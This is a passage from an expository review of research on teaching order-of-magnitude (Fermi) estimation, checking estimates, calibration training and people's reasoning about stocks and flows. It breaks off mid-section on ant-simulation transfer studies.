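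Comparison with the total would not have led to that correction by itself. With 2,500 counties, a guess of 12 towns per county implies 300 million people, so the estimate would have passed even with about ten times too many towns.

### A second route to the same number

Another reader estimated car sales without using towns. They guessed that Americans owned 300 million cars and that a car lasts between 10 and 30 years. To keep the number of cars steady, people would have to buy between 10 and 30 million a year. That is far below the other estimate of a billion, so at least one of the two had to be badly wrong.

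It doesn't agree very well with 5.5 million either. The same reader found a published figure of 254 million cars in the country. If people bought only 5.5 million a year, the average car would have to last 46 years. The two figures probably cover different sets of vehicles. American sales statistics often list pickups and sport utility vehicles separately from passenger cars, while counts of vehicles on the road often include them. So a second route can be useful even when you have looked the answer up, because it may show that the published figure measures something slightly different from what you wanted to know.

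The two routes to an estimate must not share inputs. Hofmann and colleagues say that the expectation used to test an expression must not come from that expression, but this can be hard to ensure. They calculate the strength of sunlight at the Earth by spreading the Sun's power, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, over a sphere with a radius of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, and get about 1,400 watts per square metre. They then compare this with a 2-square-metre solar panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity. Such panels are rated at about 400 watts, which implies 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre at ground level. The air removes roughly a quarter of the sunlight, so the numbers agree.

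This is a good check of the arithmetic, but it is poor evidence that the figures for the Sun's power and distance are right. Astronomers calculate the Sun's power by measuring sunlight near the Earth and multiplying by the area of the same sphere. If their distance were wrong by a factor of 2, their power would be wrong by a factor of 4, and the calculation would still give 1,400 watts. Two calculations that share an assumption can agree even if the assumption is false.

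### How much does passing a check prove?

It depends on how many wrong answers would also have passed. Suppose half of somebody's estimates are off by a factor of ten or more, and a check accepts every good estimate but rejects 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 estimates, 50 good ones and 10 bad ones will pass. An estimate that passes therefore has a 50 in 60 chance of being good, or 83%. More generally, if a share p of the estimates are good and a share q of the bad ones pass, the chance is

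p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

If a second check rejects 80% of the remaining bad estimates, only two are left and the chance rises to 96%. But if it relies on the same assumption as the first check, it might reject none of them, leaving the chance at 83%. If every bad estimate would pass a check, q is 1 and the check adds nothing. For example, a units check on the piano tuner estimate adds nothing if the formula is right and the only mistake is a bad guess at the share of homes with a piano.

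Failing a check is usually stronger evidence than passing one, but it doesn't show which number is wrong. The comparison figure may be the mistaken one, as Greenland argued about the ceiling on lung-cancer deaths.

### Do people check without being asked?

Students in physics courses mostly don't check whether an estimate is plausible. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018), in *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, interviewed 11 introductory physics students. None tested an answer by setting a quantity to a special value, and none had heard of doing so, although six were taking a course whose homework instructions specifically suggested it.

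More advanced students often know how to check an answer but don't do it. In *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013), students rarely offered checks unprompted, but when an exam question told 71 of them to check the units, 80% did it correctly. Interpreting the result was harder, and when interviewers asked four students to discuss what physics could help them interpret their solution, only one could interpret it.

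*A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) reports a similar pattern. All three pairs of students interviewed about electromagnetism considered units partway through a problem, but none checked the final expression. An exam question asked how an electric potential should behave far from the charges and whether the student's formula agreed. About a quarter of the students only put in an infinite distance and showed that the result was zero. This is a weak test because a formula that shrinks too quickly with distance also goes to zero.

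People usually seem to recheck an estimate when it surprises them. Hofmann and colleagues describe an account by the education researchers Odden and Russ, in which people start trying to make sense of something when it puzzles them or conflicts with what they believe. The account doesn't measure how often people check, but it fits the examples above. Muehlhauser immediately rejected the figure of a billion cars, while the readers of the 1975 paper apparently saw nothing odd in 66.5 billion cards. The 25 newtons in the street lamp example would probably have gone unchallenged too.

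Checking only surprising answers introduces a bias. Someone who expects about 50 piano tuners, and looks for mistakes only when the answer is above 200, will correct errors that make the estimate too high and keep errors that make it too low. It is safer to choose the checks before seeing the answer and apply them every time.

### Senseless word problems

Younger pupils often accept answers they know enough to reject. Researchers have tested this with word problems in which the obvious calculation gives a wrong or meaningless answer.

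| Problem | Obvious calculation | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce lives 17 km from school and Alice 8 km. How far apart do they live? | 17 + 8 = 25 km | Anywhere from 9 to 25 km |
| What is the temperature after mixing a jug of water at 80°F with a jug at 40°F? | 80 + 40 = 120°F | About 60°F, if the jugs are equally full |
| A bus seats 40. How many buses do 328 people need? | 328 ÷ 40 = 8.2 | 9 |
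| A boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain? | 26 + 10 = 36 | Nobody can tell |

De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer review these studies in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*. In a 1994 test of 10- and 11-year-olds in Belgium, only 17% of responses to ten such problems showed any sign of realistic thinking, even counting routine answers with a sensible comment beside them. Studies in several other countries, including Japan, Germany and Venezuela, found similar results.

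Some researchers warned pupils beforehand that certain problems might be unsolvable and invited them to mark those, but this had a weak effect at best. The Colorado Department of Education, which gives the water problem as an example, tells teachers that a general warning made no significant difference.

Changing the situation helped much more. Two of 20 children gave a realistic answer when the bus problem was part of an ordinary arithmetic test, compared with 16 of 20 in a group that had to order minivans for a party by telephone. The groups were small and the tasks weren't identical, but such a large difference is hard to explain by children not knowing that you can't order a fifth of a bus. They seem to think school arithmetic doesn't call for that knowledge. One 13-year-old said of real-world facts, "I would never think to include them in a math problem."

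Teachers may encourage this belief. In one study, 332 student teachers solved seven such problems, and 52% of their answers were unrealistic. They also marked pupils' unrealistic answers as correct more often than realistic ones (56% against 47%).

### Does teaching people to check help?

Lenz and colleagues' study suggests that mentioning checks in homework instructions isn't enough. *Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics* (Warren, 2005) describes a more thorough approach, with activities that taught students how, when and why to check their work. Warren compared two large introductory physics courses during the 2004/5 academic year. The results, published in 2010, showed a large improvement in students' understanding of checks on units and special cases, and a significant effect on how well they solved problems. These results are encouraging, but other differences between the courses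 may have contributed to them.

Hofmann and colleagues' review cites this and other studies in which explicit teaching made students check more. Students learn to check units fairly early and reliably, but they need sustained practice to use special and limiting cases, probably because they have to choose an informative case.

De Corte and colleagues describe an experiment in which one class of fifth graders worked through five units of realistic word problems, each about two and a half hours long, with group work and discussion of what counts as a good answer. Two other classes followed the normal curriculum. The experimental class's answers became more realistic, and a repeat in Germany had similarly promising results. Because the original experiment had only one experimental class, the teacher or the mix of pupils could account for some of the gain.

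Physicists seem to agree that courses should do more of this. Hofmann and colleagues asked 31 physicists who taught and did research at the University of Göttingen to rate their agreement with statements from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Average agreement was 0.86 that such strategies are indispensable to physicists, 0.66 that their own teaching had room for more of them, and 0.16 that adding them would be fundamentally difficult.

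## How is estimation taught, and do the courses work?

Most estimation teaching consists of a few general methods, practice problems and a discussion of the answers. Students seem to get better at the steps, such as handling powers of ten and planning a calculation, but few studies have measured whether their estimates also get closer to the truth. Training people to state ranges does make those ranges contain the true value more often, but perhaps mainly by making people less confident in general.

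### Fermi problems in school

Mathematics teachers mostly use Fermi problems to introduce *modelling*, which means describing a real situation with mathematics. Pupils work in small groups on a question such as how many cars are in a 3-kilometre traffic jam. They decide what matters, find some numbers, calculate an answer and compare methods with other groups.

In *Fermi problems as a hub for task design* (2024), Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín suggest that teachers split the question into parts beforehand and plan whether pupils will guess each number, measure it in an experiment, look it up or run a survey. One of their examples is to estimate how many rolls of toilet paper a country's schools use in a year. Pupils could look up the number of schoolchildren, survey the class about toilet visits, measure a roll and guess how much paper each visit takes. With 1 million children, one visit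 a day, 1 metre of paper per visit, 180 school days and 30 metres to a roll, the answer is 6 million rolls.

If the plan has pupils look up or measure every number, they learn to organise a calculation but get no practice at guessing.

Some teachers set a series of related problems. In one series, pupils estimate how many people would fit in the school courtyard, then in a town square during a protest, and finally how many trees there are in Central Park. They can test their first idea in the courtyard, but by the end they have to adapt it to a place they can't visit and to objects that aren't people. In an experiment that Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín describe, pupils who had worked through such a series were better equipped for the Central Park question than pupils who had only that question. Their methods were also more alike, since most of them worked out how many times a unit of area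 fits into the park. For example, if each tree takes up a square of 10 by 10 metres, a park of 3.4 square kilometres has 34,000 trees.

That shows the pupils had learned a method, but not that their estimates came closer to the true number of trees. If a whole class uses the same method, the pupils' errors will tend to be similar, so averaging their answers will help less.

*Fermi Estimations*, a two-lesson unit from 2026 by the Lawrence Hall of Science, a science centre at the University of California, Berkeley, is more structured. Pupils first guess the size of the answer by circling tens, hundreds, thousands, millions or billions. Then they fill in a flowchart with what they know, what they assume, the calculation and the resulting power of ten, and decide whether the answer makes sense. The first problem is to estimate how many trees were lost in Arizona's Bighorn Fire of 2020. The fire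 covered 200 square miles, a square mile is about 500 football fields, and a forested field might have 100 trees, so the estimate is 10 million.

The teacher's notes suggest checking this by assuming one tree for every 20 square feet, which puts about 200 million trees in the area. The Lawrence Hall of Science says this supports the estimate, since 10 million of 200 million trees could easily have burned. But both calculations count the trees in the same burned area, and their results differ by a factor of 20. The first puts the trees about 24 feet apart and the second about 4½ feet apart. Pupils would learn more by finding out which spacing is right than by accepting the answer.

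In the second part, pairs of pupils estimate how many house sparrows live in their community. A sample answer spreads 82 million American sparrows evenly over the country and gets 750 for a town of 25 square miles. The notes treat this as too low and suggest assuming instead that the town has 1,000 clumps of trees and grassy areas with ten sparrows each, which gives 10,000. This is a better use of a second estimate, because the disagreement leads pupils back to the assumption that sparrows are spread evenly, which they can question because sparrows live mostly near people.

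### Physics and engineering courses

University courses tend to teach general tools that work in many fields. Sanjoy Mahajan's course "The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering" is a well-known example. According to Kothiyal and Murthy (2018), in *MEttLE*, Mahajan follows five steps:

1. Describe a tool, such as "divide and conquer", which is another name for splitting.
2. Use it on an example from one field.
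3. Repeat this with examples from other fields.
4. Give students practice problems for that tool.
5. Give them more problems without indicating which tool to use.

Another common tool is *lumping*, or replacing a varying quantity with a constant one. To estimate how many Americans are under two years old, you can assume that 300 million people are spread evenly over the ages from 0 to 75. That makes 4 million people for each year of age, and 8 million under two. The real population isn't spread evenly and some people live past 75, but the answer is close, since about 4 million babies are born in the United States each year.

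The last of Mahajan's steps is important because choosing a method is part of the skill. Most of the experiments on splitting gave people the factors, so they didn't test how well people choose a method.

Engineers use estimates to rule out designs before spending time on them. In *Evaluating Design Alternatives* (2001), Dunn-Rankin, an engineering professor at the University of California, Irvine, describes having students learn a table of reference values. The table includes steel's density, concrete's strength, and rules of thumb, such as an apple weighing about 1 newton and a resting person giving off about 100 watts.

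Dunn-Rankin also has the class vote on the power of ten before calculating anything. When asked how large a solar panel a garden light needs, most students choose 100 square centimetres, a few choose 10 and some choose 1,000. The calculation, for a 10-watt lamp, gives 500, assuming the panel turns all the sunlight into electricity. At a more realistic 20% efficiency, the panel would need 2,500 square centimetres, so the students who chose 1,000 are closest.

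In the main example, students decide whether a 9-volt battery could power a wine opener. Pulling a cork takes about 10 joules, and a customer would want to open at least 50 bottles, so the battery has to store at least 500 joules. Dunn-Rankin estimates the battery's energy in four ways. The true value is 17 kilojoules.

| Starting point | Estimate | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The battery runs a 1-watt radio for 8 hours | 32 kJ | 1.9 |
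| Petrol stores 20 times as much energy per gram | 10 kJ | 1.7 |
| The battery could bring 10 to 100 cubic centimetres of water to the boil | 16.5 kJ | 1.0 |
| People would crank a wind-up radio for 2½ minutes to save a battery | 15 kJ | 1.1 |

All four are far above 500 joules, so the battery is good enough and a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. Some of the agreement is luck. In the second estimate, Dunn-Rankin assumed that petrol stores about 4 kilojoules per gram. The real figure is about 43, which also follows from the energy per gallon in the same list of rules of thumb. With that figure, the estimate would have been about 110 kilojoules, more than six times too high. It came out close only because the factor of 20 was wrong too; petrol actually stores about 125 times as much energy per gram as this battery.

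The third estimate also benefited from Dunn-Rankin's unusual choice to take the ordinary average of its bounds, 3 and 30 kilojoules. The geometric mean would have been 9.5 kilojoules, with an error ratio of 1.8. A class that looks only at the final answers would conclude that all four methods had worked as intended.

Feedback on the separate factors helps to prevent this. In *The art of estimation* (2006), Shakerin argues that engineering courses concentrate on detailed analysis and leave students poorly prepared for rough estimates. In Shakerin's exercises, first-year students start by estimating everyday lengths, weights and temperatures, and check their estimates by measurement where they can. For instance, they might estimate the weight of an arm and check it by measuring how much bathwater the arm displaces. They then use these results as reference points for harder problems about energy.

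### Practising alone

Muehlhauser's tutorial, *Fermi Estimates*, is for people without a teacher. It advises readers to round heavily, split the problem, use bounds for factors they can't guess, and check the answer against something familiar. It also shows how to approximate the geometric mean of two bounds without a calculator, by averaging the leading digits and the exponents separately. For 2 × 10⁰ and 4 × 10², this gives 3 × 10¹, or 30, and the exact answer is 28.3. If the exponents add up to an odd number, the reader rounds the average exponent down and multiplies the result by 3. The shortcut is off by at most a factor of about 1.7, which is usually small compared with the uncertainty in the bounds.

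Muehlhauser suspects that many writers of estimation books adjust their examples after looking up the answers. To avoid that, Muehlhauser made each of four estimates before seeing the true answer and promised to publish them all. The estimates were off by a factor of 1.1 for American car sales, about 2.4 for deaths in passenger-jet crashes, 1.1 for New York State's spending on schools and 8 for plays of a certain song on a music website. The car figure comes from a second attempt, after the first gave a billion cars a year.

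Students who check only their final answers can miss errors that cancel out, as the school estimate shows. Muehlhauser guessed that New York had 30 million people, that a sixth of them were at school and that each pupil cost $10,000 a year. This gives $50 billion, close to the true figure of about $53 billion. But New York has only about 20 million people. With the right population, the same method gives $33 billion, so at least one of the other guesses must have been too low.

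Muehlhauser recommends half an hour of practice a day for three months, or about 180 estimates. The practice may well help, but the advice isn't based on a study that tested people before and after such a programme.

### What different scoring rules reward

In the Science Olympiad's Fermi Questions event, contestants answer with a power of ten. They get 5 points for the right power, 3 for being one power off and 1 for being two off. Numbers round up to the next power if the leading digit is 5 or more, so everything from 500 to 4,999 counts as 10³.

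This scoring rewards a quick sense of scale, but it can measure accuracy poorly on a single question. Suppose the true value is 4,900. A guess of 510 is too low by a factor of almost ten and gets full marks, while a guess of 5,100 is off by only 4% and loses two points. These distortions should mostly even out over many questions. Contestants also gain nothing by knowing how uncertain they are. Because bad answers aren't penalized, they should guess at every question.

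The Lawrence Hall of Science's example of a close enough estimate has a similar problem. If the true number is 500, the Hall accepts anything from 100 to 1,000, so an estimate can be five times too low but only twice too high. Igor Bargatin's engineering course at the University of Pennsylvania instead accepts errors of up to a factor of three, according to Sibley's *MEAM 5490* (2024). That tolerance is the same wherever the true number falls between powers of ten.

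The Estimathon, a contest run by the trading firm Jane Street, scores ranges. Teams have 30 minutes for 13 questions and answer each with a lower and an upper bound. They can submit 18 answers in all, which leaves five for revisions. The lowest score wins:

(10 + the sum of upper ÷ lower for the correct ranges) × 2^(13 − number of correct ranges)

Each ratio is rounded down to a whole number, and a range is correct if it contains the true value. Suppose a team gets ten ranges right, with ratios of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 8. These add up to 40, so the score is

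(10 + 40) × 2³ = 400

One more correct range would halve the multiplier to 4 but add its own ratio to the sum. With a ratio of 30, for example, the score would be (50 + 30) × 4 = 320. The extra range would lower the score as long as its upper bound was less than 50 times its lower one. A very wide range would raise the score, so a team can't win by answering "between one and a billion" every time.

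However, the rule can favor ranges that a team is much less than 90% sure of. Say the team has a score of 400 and is certain of the range with the ratio of 30, which would lower its score to 320. A narrower range with a ratio of 5 would lower the score to 220 if correct and leave it at 400 if not. On average, the narrower range gives a better score if the team is more than 44% sure of it. Skilled players will therefore submit many ranges that they expect to miss fairly often. The game gives good practice at weighing precision against the risk of being wrong, but people who then give equally narrow ranges when asked for 90% confidence will be overprecise.

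### Do students' estimates improve?

Researchers have rarely tested this. In *The use and potential of Fermi problems in the STEM disciplines* (2019), Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín reviewed 91 publications on Fermi problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics teaching. Only 43 reported empirical studies, while 30 described what the authors had seen in their own teaching. The review counted the arguments for using Fermi problems and the research results separately:

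| Topic | Arguments | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation skills | 7 | 0 |
| Sense of numbers, and beliefs | 7 | 3 |
| General problem solving | 38 | 13 |
| Modelling | 7 | 23 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |

The count of zero depends partly on how Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín sorted the studies. Under problem solving, they describe a study in which ninth-grade physics students got better at taking and predicting measurements, which is close to estimation. But most of the research is about how students reason and which models they build.

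Some of the reported effects could be harmful. In one study in the review, college students became more optimistic about life elsewhere in the galaxy after estimating how common it is. Nobody knows the true answer, so nobody can tell whether their beliefs became more accurate. In another, secondary students came to trust their own calculations more than the figures in newspapers. That is good if their calculations were better, but a sign of overconfidence if they weren't.

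One of the more careful classroom studies is from France. In *Understanding of Size and Scale and Order-of-Magnitude Reasoning in Secondary Science* (2024), Loretan, Delaval and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same material to 123 students aged 15 and 16. Two classes studied *worked examples*, which show each step of a solution and the reason for it, and two did ordinary practice tasks. The same teacher taught both classes in each pair. The main part of the course took 15 hours over five weeks.

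One worked example asks for the number of seconds in a year. It writes each factor as a small number times a power of ten, then handles the numbers, powers and units separately:

365 × 24 × 3,600 = (3.65 × 2.4 × 3.6) × 10²⁺¹⁺³ ≈ 3 × 10⁷ seconds

Students explained the steps to one another and used the result in the next example. Light travels 3 × 10⁸ metres a second and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a light year is about 9 × 10¹⁵ metres. Later they moved on to less familiar tasks, such as using pictures to estimate how fast hair grows.

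The table shows scores in the last week, adjusted for gender, earlier grades and, where available, pre-course test scores. The last column is in standard deviations.

| Test | Practice tasks | Worked examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, scales and units, multiple choice | 40% | 50% | 0.61 |
| Unit conversion and powers of ten, out of 3 | 1.28 | 1.59 | Not significant |
| Naming something of a given length, out of 8 | 4.18 | 5.43 | 0.59 |
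| Near transfer, out of 6 | 3.42 | 4.15 | 0.53 |
| Far transfer, out of 6 | 2.55 | 3.27 | 0.59 |

*Transfer* is the use of a skill on tasks unlike those it was learned on. In the near-transfer task, students scaled the Earth's history to a 24-hour day and worked out when humans appeared (about two minutes before midnight). In the far-transfer task, they had to make sense of France's national debt of 2 trillion euros. They could, for example, divide it by the population to get about 30,000 euros per person.

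These are solid gains, but the classes with practice tasks, which served as the comparison, seem to have learned very little from the course. Before adjustment, their scores rose only from 35% to 38% on multiple-choice questions with three options, where guessing alone would get 33% right. The two classes with worked examples rose from 39% to 52%. With only two classes for each method, and no random assignment of students, differences between the classes could also explain part of the gap.

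Loretan and colleagues also mention an earlier review in which worked examples had no clear effect on transfer, so the method's success may depend on details such as having students explain each step. Only the second year's students took the transfer tasks, and only after the course.

None of the tests in the table asked for an estimate and scored how far it was from the true value. They covered things an estimator needs, such as units and familiar lengths, which students often lack. In a study that Loretan and colleagues cite, 75% of first-year chemistry students thought, even after a general chemistry course, that a line of carbon atoms across a printed dot would contain 6 × 10²³ atoms, the number in 12 grams of carbon. A line across a dot half a millimetre wide would contain a few million.

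All the tests took place by the eighth week, straight after the course, so the study doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

Engineering students have similar gaps. In *Understanding estimation and its relation to engineering education* (1999), Linder asked mechanical engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere to estimate quantities such as the energy in a small battery and the air resistance on a cyclist. Even final-year students had trouble applying basic concepts, and they found force and energy especially hard to estimate. Kothiyal et al. (2016) report that when Linder compared students with working engineers, the engineers got the right order of magnitude in their own field and were off by a few orders outside it, while the students were off by several orders in both cases.

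This study measured accuracy but didn't test a course. The engineers' results suggest that experience with particular quantities matters a great deal, since their skill didn't carry over well to other fields. The comparison can't prove this, because people who become engineers and stay in the job may have been better at estimating from the start. Linder also found that rough estimation had little in common with the usual coursework, which may explain why four years of that coursework had helped so little.

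Kothiyal and Murthy built software to teach estimation. They watched two experienced engineers make estimates and designed the program around the order in which the engineers worked. Students first describe how a machine works, then identify which quantities affect one another, and only then write an equation. They then calculate an answer and evaluate it. The program provides a simulator, background reading and questions that prompt students to check their work.

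The test problem was to estimate the electrical power for a 7-kilogram model car that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared over 10 metres. The force needed is 7 newtons, and the car reaches about 4.5 metres per second, so the motor must deliver about 31 watts at the end of the track, plus losses to friction and heat. One student first got 10 kilowatts and found the mistake after the program suggested a comparison with a vacuum cleaner.

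Kothiyal and Murthy analysed the results of ten students who used a program to solve an estimation problem. Before using it, five of the ten were off by an order of magnitude on a nearly identical problem. With the program, all ten got the right order of magnitude. But they were using a simulator that showed how the quantities were related, and some of them read their equation off its graphs. They had also just practised on the earlier problem. The study had no comparison group and did not test the students afterwards without the program, though Kothiyal and Murthy planned such a test for the next version.

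In interviews, the students said they had learned a systematic process and would use it again. Their answers to the program's questions showed that they knew they should judge whether a value was reasonable, but most couldn't because they had little sense of what reasonable values were.

### Training people to give better ranges

Calibration training is easier to evaluate, because its goal is a measurable hit rate. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests. After each test, analysts see the right answers and how their confidence compared with their results.

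The course teaches analysts to start with extremely wide ranges and then apply two checks. In one, an analyst who claims to be 90% sure of a range imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the range contains the true value and spinning a wheel that has a 90% chance of winning the same amount. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range. The other check is to assume the answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.

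The course also teaches people that they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 of their 20 ranges contain the truth. This test is lenient, because a person whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time would still score at least 14 about nine times out of ten.

Kelly and Mandel gave the analysts 20 questions about the populations of large cities before the course and 20 similar ones afterwards, asking for 90% ranges. Their averages imply that the hit rate rose from about 40% to about 70%, a large improvement but still well short of 90%. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the test a second time.

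The higher hit rate could simply reflect much wider ranges. One analyst gave single cities populations well above 10 billion, more than the world's population. Excluding that analyst didn't change the conclusions. Winkler's score would have shown whether the extra hits were worth the loss of precision.

The analysts also judged whether statements such as "New York had a larger population than Tokyo" were true, and stated their confidence in each answer. On these questions they were already *under*confident before the course, when they got about 80% right. Afterward they got 76% right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But their confidence fell by more than their accuracy did, so their underconfidence grew by 0.37 standard deviations.

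After the course, analysts were less confident about both their ranges and their true-or-false answers. If it had made them better at telling what they knew, they should have become less confident about the ranges but more confident about the true-or-false answers. Those who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence, which fits its content, since it covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence.

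The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The two tasks differ in several ways, and a person could learn something about setting bounds that doesn't help with true-or-false questions. The main measure for those questions was the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. It doesn't show whether analysts were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, which would be a more direct test of whether they know what they know.

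Half of the analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course, and 87% within five days, so the study can't show whether the wider ranges became a habit. Other training with feedback has also reduced overconfidence, including among geopolitical forecasters, but results vary between studies and tasks.

An employer thinking of buying such a course should first find out whether its staff tend to be overconfident or underconfident. Kelly and Mandel note that earlier studies found Canadian analysts to be underconfident in their actual forecasts. Most of an analyst's forecasts are about whether something will happen, which is closer to a true-or-false question than to guessing a city's population. The course could make these forecasts worse.

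## Does practice with simple estimates improve judgement about complex systems?

Nobody seems to have tested this question directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In a forecasting tournament, a course of at most an hour made volunteers' forecasts of world events 6% to 12% more accurate. But when researchers showed graduate students a graph of people entering and leaving a store, fewer than a third could tell when the store was emptiest, although most had strong mathematical training.

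In a *complex system*, such as a fishery, an epidemic or an economy, the parts affect one another through feedback, delays or thresholds, so the system doesn't behave like a simple product of factors. The hope is that someone who practises estimating the number of piano tuners in a city will also reason better about fisheries.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to practise Fermi problems or to spend the same time on other numerical work, such as algebra. Everyone would then answer questions about systems with feedback, delays or thresholds, such as how a lake's fish population changes after catches are limited. The comparison group needs work of its own because people may try harder after any course. A third group could study feedback directly, to show whether that is a better use of the time than Fermi practice. Testing everyone again some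 months later would show whether any gains last.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 44% of the comparison group answered a question correctly, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 54%. The French classroom study of worked examples had 123 students in total.

### How far does a skill have to travel?

Transfer can be *near*, to similar tasks, or *far*, to very different ones. Researchers have used "far" for a wide range of distances, so in 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed describing the distance along six dimensions. The examples below are for a student who has practised the piano-tuner estimate in class.

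| Dimension | Nearer | Farther |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The number of hairdressers in a city | The recovery of a fishery |
| Place | The same classroom | An office |
| Time | The same afternoon | A year later |
| Purpose | An exercise | A decision about money |
| Company | Alone, as in practice | In a committee |
| Format | A written question | A discussion or a simulation |

Barnett and Ceci also classified transfer by what people learn, which ranges from a fixed procedure to a general principle, and by whether they have to recognise for themselves that it applies. The второй distinction matters for Fermi estimation because students who are asked for an estimate already know which skill to use. In the French study, making sense of the national debt was far from the lessons in subject matter, but students did it at school within weeks of them.

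Results for far transfer have mostly been disappointing. In a 2016 review of commercial brain-training programs, the psychologist Daniel Simons and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less that they improve at similar tasks, and little that they improve at distant ones. The comparison is loose, because these programs mostly exercise memory and attention, whereas Fermi practice teaches a method. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a literature review posted on an online forum, also concludes that far transfer is hard to achieve. It suggests practising at the edge of one's ability, examining mistakes and talking about one's strategies, all of which a Fermi class can easily include.

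### When is the store fullest?

The simplest part of a complex system is a total that rises and falls. Researchers call the total a *stock*, and whatever adds to it or takes from it a *flow*. The water in a bathtub is a stock, with the tap as its inflow and the drain as its outflow.

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) tested whether people can work out a stock from its flows. One of their problems gives the number of people entering and leaving a store in each of 12 minutes, and asks when the most and the fewest people were inside. The last two columns of the table below show the working.

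| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net change | Total compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

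The store is fullest at the end of minutes 6 and 7, and emptiest at the end of minute 12. The official answer for the fullest point is minute 7, but Cronin and colleagues accepted answers within a minute of it. The table also gives a lower bound on the number of people inside at the start, though the task doesn't require it. There must have been at least 12, because a store can't hold fewer than zero people.

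A person can answer without the running total. The number of people inside rises until minute 6, because more people enter than leave, and falls from minute 8. The net loss after the peak (24 people) is larger than the gain before it (12), so the number is lowest at the end.

Minutes 2 and 9 are tempting but wrong answers, because the store is still filling after minute 2, when it gains people fastest, and still emptying after minute 9, when it loses them fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the *correlation heuristic*, the assumption that a total has the same pattern as the flows that change it.

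Most people in their experiments got at least one of the two questions wrong. The groups worked from different data, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.

| Participants and task | Fullest: correct | Emptiest: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 173 graduate students, 30-minute graph | 44% | 31% |
| 78 similar students, the 12-minute data as a table | 54% | 45% |
| 47 undergraduates, 30-minute graph about a store, a bathtub or two cars | 28% | 26% |
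| 32 undergraduates who could leave early if they were right, first attempt | 16% | 13% |
| 37 undergraduates, 5-minute graph after a warm-up exercise | 27% | 38% |

The 173 graduate students were taking a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% correctly read from the graph when the most people entered and when the most left. Yet 29% thought the store was fullest when it was gaining people fastest, and 30% thought it was emptiest when it was losing them fastest. Many others said it was impossible to tell from the graph.

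Cronin and colleagues then ruled out several simple explanations. The task was no easier when it used a bathtub, a much more familiar stock than a store. Motivation didn't explain the errors either, since students who could leave an hour-long session as soon as they had everything right did no better at first than students with no such incentive. After each attempt they learned which answers were wrong. By the sixth attempt, about four-fifths had the right answer to each question, and the rest never got it. Some of the improvement could have come from trying one prominent point on the graph after another.

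In the final experiment, 282 graduate students had to draw the number of people in the store over time. 54% drew the right shape, and 71% of the wrong drawings had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net change. The success rate ranged from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve.

These problems have no feedback, delays or thresholds, so real systems should be harder. The same mistake also affects judgements about policy. Cronin and colleagues note that people emit greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes remove them. Suppose emissions are 10 units a year and removal is 5. If emissions were cut by 30% and removal stayed the same, 7 units would go in and 5 would come out, so the amount in the air would still rise by 2 units a year. Someone who expects the total to follow emissions will think it has started to fall.

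The results suggest that being good with numbers is not enough, since most of these graduate students had far more mathematical training than a Fermi course provides. More experience in a field may not help either. Among people with medical training, neither age nor the length of that training predicted how well they did on stock-and-flow problems.

### A five-minute warm-up

One of these experiments comes close to a direct test, on a very small scale. Cronin and colleagues gave 37 undergraduates a simple calculation before the main problem. A store starts empty, and each minute 10 people enter and 5 leave. The students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. The answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

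Nearly half the students (18 of 37) got this wrong, mostly by writing 5 every time. On the main problem, 27% of the whole group correctly said when the store was fullest and 38% when it was emptiest. Among similar students who didn't get the warm-up in an earlier semester, the figures were 8% and 16%. Both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the groups weren't randomly assigned.

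Almost all the gain came from students who had done the warm-up correctly. Of those students, 53% and 68% answered the two questions correctly, compared with none and 6% of the others. The exercise may have helped the students who could do it, or it may only have identified those who already understood accumulation. Either way, this was near transfer, because the main problem came immediately afterwards and was also about people in a store.

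### From ants to pattern detectors

The psychologist Robert Goldstone and colleagues have tested whether people can apply a principle learned from one complex system to another. In one of their computer simulations, students set rules for how ants move towards food, aiming to get every patch of food covered. If all the ants move equally towards each patch, they crowd together in the middle. If only the nearest ant moves, some ants may never move at all. The best rule is for the nearest ant to move a lot and the others a little.

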